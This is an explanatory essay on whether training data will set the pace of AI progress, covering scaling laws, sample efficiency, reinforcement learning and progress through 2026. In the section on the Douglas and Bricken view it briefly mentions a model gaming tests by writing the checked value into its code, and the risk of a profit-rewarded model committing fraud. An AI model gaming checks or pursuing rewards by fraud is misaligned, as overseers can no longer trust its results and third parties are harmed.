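# Whether training data will limit the pace of AI progress if the main research problems are already solved

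## What training data is and how a shortage could slow AI

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing rules for it to follow. A training procedure then changes the parameters until the network's predictions fit a very large set of examples, called the training data. Chatbots, coding assistants and the agents that now do office tasks on a computer all use models made this way, so their abilities depend heavily on which examples their developers could get.

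Some researchers think that the main research problems in AI are already solved and that the supply of data now determines how fast AI improves. This position assumes both that current training methods would be good enough with the right data and that getting that data will take long enough to set the pace. A person can accept one claim without the other. They may trust current methods but expect chips and electricity to run short long before data does, or they may agree that data is the limit today but see this as a flaw in methods that need too many examples. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a better algorithm could learn a job from as few examples as a person needs, while a current one might need millions. On that view, the severity of a data shortage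 depends on the learning algorithm.

### How a language model is made

Developers count text in tokens, the units a model reads, which are usually words or parts of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts one token at about 0.8 of an English word, so a novel of 80,000 words is roughly 100,000 tokens.

Training starts with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the data, because the text already supplies the correct next token. Almost any writing can therefore be used for pretraining, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The work is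 in collecting the text, stripping out menus and boilerplate, removing duplicates and choosing the mixture.

Most companies keep the amount of training data they use secret, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the amounts for every stage. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on about 22 trillion. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning a model had written or rewritten them. The team then added "mid-training", which has the same objective as pretraining but uses 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully from long documents, reasoning, code, and trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent working through a task).

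After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. To make it useful as one, developers train it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. The responses may come from people or from a stronger model. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, uses far less text than pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens for it, about 2% of the number used in pretraining. Many developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements about which of two answers is better.

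In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the procedure makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. The model writes the attempts itself instead of imitating existing text. The developer has to supply the task and a reliable way of scoring it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another recent model, describes a scorer that checks mathematical answers against known solutions and runs the model's code against tests, rewarding the code only if it passes all of them. The K2 Team used sandboxes, a search engine and simulated users as settings for their model to act in. Because one task can yield many attempts, a token count is a poor measure of how much data a developer has at this stage. The number and variety of tasks matter more, as does how hard the scoring is to fool.

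Developers usually follow the order just given. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. But the order can vary. For their largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate specialists, merged them into one model, and then trained it on a final round of demonstrations to fix the weaknesses they found.

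### Why more compute calls for more data

Compute, in this field, means the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Processing one token takes about six operations for each parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. With N parameters and D tokens, that gives

C ≈ 6ND

A developer with a fixed budget C therefore faces a choice. A bigger model leaves room for fewer tokens, and a smaller one for more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best split by training more than 400 models, the largest with some 16 billion parameters. In one of their experiments they held compute fixed and varied the size of the model. The error traced a valley, because the small models lacked capacity and the large ones had seen too little text. They summed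 up all their runs in a scaling law, a fitted formula for the model's error, or "loss":

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the next word can't always be foreseen. The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having too little data. Each penalty shrinks only as its own input grows, so adding parameters does not reduce the data penalty. The fitted value of β is about 0.28, so ten times as much data still leaves a little over half of the data penalty.

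Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This overturned the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

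The amount of data that a given budget calls for now follows in two steps. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20. Solving for D:

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP calls for some 18 trillion tokens, or around 15 trillion words, and a model of roughly 900 billion parameters. The token count comes from multiplying 10^26 by 20 and dividing by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^26, then taking the square root, which is about 1.8 × 10^13. Hoffmann and colleagues published a similar projection of 21.2 trillion tokens for a slightly larger run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP.

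The need for data grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. That is still hard to supply, because developers multiply their compute every few years and people do not write ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues use the same formula to project how much text future models will need.

The figure of 18 trillion tokens is only a rough guide to the scale of the need, because it rests on a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that may not hold in every case. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper was ambiguous about the sizes of its models, with readings that differed by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under each reading and got a ratio of about 20 every time. When they deliberately distorted the sizes, the results changed more in some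 cases, mainly because the best ratio shifted as compute grew, but only when the errors were sizeable. The ratio does depend on the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which a lower ratio was best for higher-quality data. The ratio also comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion. And a run of 10^26 FLOP uses more than a hundred times as much compute as the largest one that Hoffmann and colleagues carried out.

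Many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining, because a small model is cheaper to run once millions of people use it. Overtraining requires much more data and produces a somewhat weaker model for the same training compute. The K2-Horizon model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. By the formula, the compute-optimal amount for its training budget would have been under 2 trillion tokens.

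All of this concerns pretraining. The formula does not estimate how many demonstrations or scored tasks a model needs in later stages of training, where the amount of data may not be the main difficulty.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

People who say AI is running out of data can mean different things. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. Each has a parallel in learning to drive.

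A shortage of quantity means that a developer needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more programming tasks of the same difficulty. A learner driver who has had five good lessons on quiet streets and needs thirty more like them has the same kind of shortage. The forecast that models will use up the public stock of human text around the end of this decade is about quantity.

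Training data can also be plentiful but poor in quality. If the examples cover the right skill but show it done badly, more of them will not help much. Developers respond by paying experts for worked solutions to hard problems, building harder tasks, or throwing out the worst material. Throwing material out leaves less data, so a developer can't always fix quality and quantity at once.

Training data can also have gaps in coverage, where the examples leave out a skill altogether. A driver who has had excellent lessons, but only on dry roads, hasn't learned to drive on snow. Forethought gives the example of a model that may have seen many finished financial spreadsheets without ever seeing an analyst build one, with the false starts and checks along the way. The web has plenty of finished work but far fewer records of how it was done.

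Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* illustrates narrow coverage by comparing AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, with the language model GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. Mechanize attributes the difference mainly to training data. The company sells training environments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The comparison is also imperfect, because AlphaGo Zero's network took in board positions and could not have read an essay whatever data it was trained on. But it does show that more compute alone does not give a system a wider range of abilities.

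Coverage is also the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on the learner. An experienced driver from a rainy country may cope with snow on the first attempt. If a model generalises well, meaning that what it learned on some tasks carries over to others, a modest set of examples can cover many tasks. Otherwise, its developers may have to collect data for each job, and perhaps for each part of each job. Much of the disagreement about whether the methods suffice is about how well models generalise.

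### Slower progress, or none

A shortage of training data may stop AI progress, so that no amount of money or effort can produce further gains, or it may only slow progress, so that each gain costs more or takes longer. People often cite evidence of a slowdown as if it were evidence of a halt.

Under the scaling law, if the amount of data D stays fixed while the number of parameters N grows without limit, the penalty for too few parameters shrinks toward zero but the penalty for too little data doesn't change, so the error levels off and progress halts. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) worked through this case in a revised version of their forecast, assuming a stock of 300 trillion tokens. They found that training larger models on that stock could still bring gains equivalent to scaling up compute-optimal training by up to about a hundredfold before progress plateaued. Even then, progress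 would halt only for a developer with no other source of data and no better way to use the text, and they expected new techniques to arrive in time. A gap in what the data covers would probably delay progress rather than halt it. For example, someone can record how analysts build spreadsheets, but it is unclear how long that would take and how much it would cost. For AI systems that do AI research, Forethought likewise concludes that data will slow progress but not stop it.

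Compute is the other possible limit on AI progress. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that obtaining enough chips had so far been the only major obstacle to scaling. Electricity supply, chip factory capacity and expense can also limit compute. Forethought points out that researchers can reuse the same dataset across experiments, whereas each experiment needs its own compute.

For pretraining, the formula shows whether compute or data is the limit. If a developer has more than √(20C/6) tokens of usable text, compute is the limit, and more text of the same sort would add little unless the developer wanted to overtrain. If the developer has less than that, data is the limit. There is no such threshold for demonstrations or scored tasks, but spending gives a hint. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse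 if data ever became the bottleneck.

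## The view that the methods suffice and data is what remains

The most explicit case for this view comes from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), an interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bricken expects AI to take over white-collar work within five years even if AI research stalls completely and models stay strong at some tasks and weak at others. He argues that data on those jobs is valuable and easy enough to collect, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided that developers have enough of the right data. He said collecting it is trivially worthwhile compared with the salaries employers pay for such work.

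Neither man expected research to stall. That was their worst case, and better methods could only bring the date forward. Douglas thought a "drop-in" white-collar worker, an AI that could replace a remote employee, was very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined in five".

They were confident because reinforcement learning had recently begun to work well on language models. Douglas said that developers now had an algorithm that could reach the level of a human expert, given the right feedback. He added that they had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics, where the feedback is unusually clean; for example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. Human ratings are a worse guide, since people tend to prefer longer answers whether or not they are better. Even tests are imperfect, because a model may find the value a test checks for and write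 it into its code.

Reinforcement learning is much older than language models, so Douglas also had to explain why it should work on office tasks now. A system can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, had a signal to learn from because one side usually wins. A program that clicked at random would never complete a tax return, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining gets round this problem because a model that has read the web can already complete some tasks some of the time, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

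### What the data would be

Patel did not accept the claim, and asked whether Douglas meant pretraining on a record of everything people do at work or building reinforcement learning tasks out of screen recordings. Douglas had a mixture in mind. A model would first learn from recordings how people carry out ordinary work, then practise on long tasks whose results are easy to judge, such as making money on the internet. A developer can check whether a website works, whether it stays up and whether people like it, without marking each step of building it.

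Long tasks can be easier to judge than short ones, contrary to a common intuition. It is easier to see whether a business made a profit than whether one paragraph of its plan is good. The difficulty is that an untrained model almost never finishes a long task, and so almost never earns a reward. Training on the recordings is meant to make success frequent enough to learn from. Douglas said that a developer who could "pre-train on every screen in America" could set very different tasks from those the existing internet allows. Such recordings would fill the gap in coverage that Forethought illustrates with its spreadsheet example.

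Profit is easy to measure, but rewarding a model for it is dangerous because fraud is also profitable. Douglas himself thought the goal of making money online left enormous room for misaligned behaviour. Even when an outcome is easy to score, there still needs to be a check on how the model achieved it.

Patel worried mainly that developers would have to build a custom environment for every skill and spend a decade doing it. Douglas replied that they can choose whether to use more of people's time or more compute. They can pay experts to break a task into steps and grade each one, or let the model make many more attempts and reward only the final result. In 2025 the companies strongly favoured compute. He illustrated this by comparing the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia with the much smaller revenue of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. He conceded that some feedback can't be sped up.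 Progress in biology, unlike progress in mathematics, depends partly on how fast cells grow.

### The argument step by step

Douglas and Bricken were talking, not writing a proof, but their argument can be set out as follows.

1. Suppose that training algorithms stop improving. (This is a supposition, which both men think false.)
2. With enough examples and a reliable way of scoring attempts, today's algorithms can bring a model up to the standard of a competent employee on any white-collar task. (Empirical.)
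3. Developers can get such examples and scores for nearly all the tasks that make up white-collar jobs. (Empirical.)
4. Getting them costs far less than the salaries paid for the work. (Empirical.)
5. If the return is that large, some company will make the investment within a few years. (An assumption about how companies behave, also empirical, for which neither man argued.)

It follows that AI will take over white-collar work within some years even if nobody improves the algorithms.

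Patel questioned the second premise, citing a Tsinghua University study in which a model without reinforcement learning could solve the same problems as one with it, given enough tries. That would suggest that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and so could not supply skills missing from the pretraining data. Douglas answered that the study had probably used far less compute for reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining, and that DeepMind's game-playing systems had learned superhuman skills from reward alone. Those systems show that reinforcement learning can create new ability when the reward signal is clean enough, but not that office work offers such a signal.

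The third premise depends on how well models generalise. Douglas expected the unevenness to fade as developers trained on more kinds of task, much as GPT-4 had moved beyond the narrow skills of earlier models, each tuned for one purpose. He pointed to a version of Claude that could find bad behaviour researchers had hidden in another model, although nobody had used reinforcement learning to train it for that task. Bricken was more cautious, and said that one habit models learned through reinforcement learning, backing up to try another approach, was not yet generalising very well.

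Poor generalisation would not defeat the argument, because Bricken allowed for teaching every task separately, but it would raise the cost. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation and earn $60,000 a year each, or $6 billion in total. If the job consists of 500 distinct tasks and the data for each costs $1 million, the data costs $500 million, about one month's pay for the whole occupation. For an occupation of 1,000 people with the same salary and number of tasks, it would cost more than eight years' pay. The fourth premise is therefore much more likely to hold for accountants than for specialists in a small branch of maritime insurance, unless what a model learns from large occupations carries over to small ones.

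Douglas also granted that there was no evidence that models learn from as few examples as people do. He argued that more data and compute would make up for this too, but critics of the view treat it as the central unsolved problem.

None of the five premises is that data will set the pace of AI progress, and the fourth is a reason to doubt it. If data costs so little relative to its value, money will not hold developers back, and data can be the limit only if it takes a long time to collect. Douglas himself expected compute to be scarce instead, saying it would become the most valuable resource in the world if AI became able to do white-collar work.

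### Yao, Morris and Altman

Three other statements from 2025 often appear alongside this argument. They make different claims, and only one of them puts data at the centre.

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, came closest to saying that the methods are finished. In *The Second Half* (2025), he argued that AI had found a working recipe: pretrain a model on a vast amount of language, scale up, and let it reason in words before it acts. In 2019 he had trained GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventure games without this reasoning. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and was no better at the next one. A person playing a new game first thinks about it, and might realize that a dungeon is dangerous and a weapon would help. Reasoning lets a model do the same, and so apply what it learned in pretraining to new situations.

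With the recipe in place, Yao wrote, a researcher's new method might improve results on a task by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without aiming at that task. He concluded that choosing what to train for, and measuring it properly, now matters more than inventing methods. He did not say that data was running out or that the recipe was enough for real work. He observed that AI had beaten people at exams and games while the economy had barely changed, and he blamed tests that differ from jobs. In a typical test, each task is separate, whereas a software engineer gets better as she learns her company's code. Yao thought that models needed long-term memory to improve in this way, and he wanted new tests partly because they would force researchers to invent methods beyond the recipe.

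The researcher Jack Morris made the strongest claim for data. In an essay reprinted as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), he listed four breakthroughs and tied each to a new source of training data:

| Breakthrough | Source of data it opened up |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images |
| Transformers, the network design behind most language models (2017) | Text from the web |
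| Learning from human feedback (2022) | People's judgements of which answers are good |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

The underlying ideas were old. Morris traced the pretraining objective to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the main reinforcement learning technique to 1992. He also described a group that spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer and got roughly the same performance as a transformer on the same data. He took this as a hint that each dataset limits performance no matter which method is used, and predicted that the next big advance would come from new data, perhaps from video or robots.

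Morris's history supports a weaker conclusion. The web existed for more than twenty years before 2017, and by his own account it only became usable for training with transformers. He replied that some other design might have worked. If so, no particular method was essential, but an adequate one still had to exist. Even if two designs perform equally well on one dataset, a third might learn more from it. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of past progress came from data.

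Of the three statements, Sam Altman's is the best known and the least specific. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections*, a post from January 2025, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which, according to Time, OpenAI has defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman did not say what the method was or mention data as a limit. He also wrote that there is "still so much we don't know". Time reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field, rejected the idea that AGI was basically a solved problem, and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thought there was too much uncertainty to make such declarations.

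### The record since 2025

These statements all date from the first half of 2025. AI has since improved fast enough to make the second premise look much stronger.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Douglas had forecast that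 by mid-2026 agents would do close to what a junior software engineer does in a day, and the November figure of up to 27 hours is well past that.

The Remote Labor Index tests the claim about white-collar work more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A rise that large in thirteen months is strong evidence that current methods work on more than puzzles and code. Still, the best agent fails on most of the projects, and a freelance project is easier to hand over than a job because it comes with a brief and a definite end.

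The results in mathematics are more dramatic. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that the first computer-checked version ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Months before Douglas spoke, Morris had cited a score of 5% on a mathematical olympiad as a sign that the abilities of language models were oversold. The proof is excellent evidence that AI can solve problems of the highest difficulty when a computer can check the answer. But it is weak evidence for the third premise, because computers can't check the results of most office tasks in this way.

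AI has done less well on tasks where scoring needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments.

Figures from everyday work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from such data that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that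 a machine can mark, and so exaggerate what AI can do at work. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose what to give their agents and may hand over harder work as the agents improve. Even so, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Methods changed as well

The results since 2025 show that the general approach can achieve a lot. They are much weaker evidence that it needed no further improvement, because researchers kept improving it throughout the period.

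How much this matters depends on what "current algorithms" means. If it means the broad recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, developers already had it in May 2025, and the gains since then support the claim. If it means the particular training procedures used that month, the gains are little evidence either way, and testing the claim would require running those procedures on today's data and compute. Douglas and Bricken need the narrower meaning, because they supposed that algorithmic progress had stopped.

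Research on methods continued. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2025 as the year in which reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks became a major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mainly from people. Some pretraining specialists said they had worked out solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important ideas.

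METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, where Douglas and Bricken worked when they made their case. It estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR thought that a large new dataset might have started the speed-up, but that this would not explain why it lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Research at an AI company includes building datasets and training environments, so an unknown part of the speed-up may have come from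 better data.

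## The view that basic research problems are still open

Critics can accept all of these results and still hold that a basic research problem remains, because current methods learn too little from each example. On this view, data runs short because the methods need so much of it. A trainee who needed a million worked examples to learn bookkeeping would have a learning problem, even if her employer could supply them all.

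The AI researcher Beren Millidge inferred from AI companies' spending that basic research problems are still open. The companies pay experts to record their work step by step, and they pay engineers to build practice versions of websites and office software. Millidge concluded that models that need such training material "still lack the critical core of learning" that an AGI would have. Patel quoted the passage in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) and applied it to robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is good enough to do useful work. The software learns much more slowly, so developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach it to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

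The inference is suggestive but not conclusive, and Millidge said it had moved him only slightly towards expecting AGI later. Companies may buy examples just because that is the cheapest way to improve this year's product. Their spending shows that the current method is profitable, but a better one could still be close or far away.

### From scaling back to research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, has made two claims that people often treat as one. He made the first on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) quotes him as saying that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end". According to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, his reason was that compute keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet".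 He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data". This claim was about the supply of data, so someone who thinks current methods are excellent could agree with it and look for other data.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could count on a better model if they added data and compute. He thought the age of scaling was ending. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He believed that some principle of learning was missing and that people are proof that it exists.

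Sutskever would not say what he thought the principle was, so nobody outside his company, Safe Superintelligence, can assess it. He also has a stake in the matter, because the company had raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach. The large gains of 2026 do not settle whether he was right, because developers made them with bigger budgets and new methods at the same time.

### Sample efficiency

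Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. In June 2026, Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than language models.

The estimate assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words by the age of 18, or 260 million tokens, which Patel rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of a leading model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times his figure for a person, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so a million-fold gap would require 200 trillion. Published figures give lower ratios. The largest K2-Horizon model had 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, about 75,000 times Patel's figure for a person. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) gives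 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, about 200,000 times that figure. "A hundred thousand-fold" would fit the known cases better than "a million-fold", though the change would hardly weaken the argument.

A more serious weakness is that the ratio compares total reading, but a model learns more from its reading than any one person does, including law, medicine and dozens of languages. Sutskever answered that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would not make some of the mistakes that models make.

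Patel's comparisons of single skills avoid this problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that, even counting all 16 years of earlier life as training, the teenager has had a thousandth or less of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. The gap also persists after pretraining, when a model already has a broad education. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. According to Patel, teaching a model each skill also takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers.

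Reinforcement learning is wasteful partly because each attempt yields very little information. If a model works through a long task and learns only whether it succeeded, it gains at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that on the longest chains of reasoning a model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens it writes. Sutskever thought a "value function", which estimates how well a task is going before it ends, would speed up reinforcement learning. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong before the game is over. Sutskever did not expect a value function to cure poor generalisation.

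### Whether the comparison is fair

The usual objection is that evolution has shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn arrives with a kind of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold it. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs fit in less than a gigabyte, whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could still have passed down something compact, such as the layout of the brain, a drive like curiosity, or a good rule for learning. Sutskever grants that evolution probably explains much of human vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm than models do.

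Knowledge from earlier in life also helps people learn quickly. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and monsters. People who had finished the original in under two minutes took more than twenty to finish the disguised version. Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore knowledge that players already had, and the post argues that it is unfair to compare these players with a network that starts from random numbers.

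Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher whom the post criticises, answered in the comments with a version of the driving example in which a developer gives a known general-purpose algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, games and books, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. Byrnes is sure that it would not drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is far more than 30 hours. The author also conceded that a few algorithmic ideas were missing.

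Another objection is that children take in far more than words. The post estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, at about 12 million bits a second over 200 million waking seconds. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at four bits a token. Measured this way, the child has had 15 times as much data as the model. But this cannot be the main explanation for fast learning, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, as both Patel and Byrnes point out. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading probably also take in fewer words than Patel's 200 million.

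The size of the brain can explain only a little. It has roughly 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have parameters, and larger models do need less data. The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues puts a limit on how much less:

1. In a compute-optimal model, the penalty for too few parameters is β/α times the penalty for too little data. With their fitted values of 0.28 and 0.34, that is 0.82 times.
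2. An infinitely large model has no parameter penalty. Its data penalty could therefore be 1.82 times as large with no change in the total error.
3. The data penalty shrinks in proportion to D^0.28, so the model could manage with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

Patel rounds this to ten, so even an infinitely large model would close only a small part of the 100,000-fold gap. The formula describes models trained in the current way, so he concludes that people must be on a different curve.

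### Learning within a session

In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, Charlie O'Neill accepts the gap but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Training is slow and happens once, whereas users interact with the finished model, which can learn from very little. It can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. It does this without changing its parameters, by drawing on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

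ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet (2026) introduced in March, tests this ability. It puts the player into small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. People could solve all the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat. It divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs ten times as many actions gets about 1% even if it finishes (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

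Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. The comparison covers only the levels it completed, which may have been the easier ones for it. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a new environment from about as much experience as a person needs, at least when the environment is small and tidy. This strongly supports O'Neill's view. Patel agrees that models learn efficiently within a session, but objects that they cannot keep what they learn after it ends.

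Some systems also learn from less data during training by using more computation. EfficientZero V2 gets about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beats the human score on 15 of them. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scores 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. It builds an internal model of each game and uses it to plan ahead, simulating many steps for each one it actually plays. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without ever playing the game, and did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. If such methods worked for office tasks, which are much harder to simulate than a game, they would ease a data shortage but make compute scarcer.

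### Continual learning

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while it works and retains what it learns. Today's models mostly don't do this. Their developers fix the parameters before release, and whatever a model works out with one user is lost when the session ends unless someone writes it down.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Patel's example of writing an essay with a model. The model's first four paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them. By then it can follow his style and make good suggestions, but in the next session it starts from zero. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing notes on what went wrong to a new student who has never played. He thinks employees are valuable mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that clever people who couldn't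 do this would be much less useful.

Mowshowitz thought most of this was a matter of effort. A user can give the model earlier essays with corrections, keep notes where it will find them, or retrain it from time to time. Even the saxophone lesson looks less hopeless if the notes can run to millions of tokens and the teacher can return the same student to an earlier point as often as he likes. Mowshowitz added that training people is expensive too, and that a doctor needs more than a decade of training. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference is one of degree. He said people also learn on the job by noticing what went well, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction.

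Douglas and Bricken's answer was in effect to train the AI for the job beforehand. In 2025 they expected that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to do their taxes, and it would gather the receipts, email people for missing invoices and file the return. Patel gave even odds that AI could do this by 2028 and could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel still described progress in operating a computer as slow.

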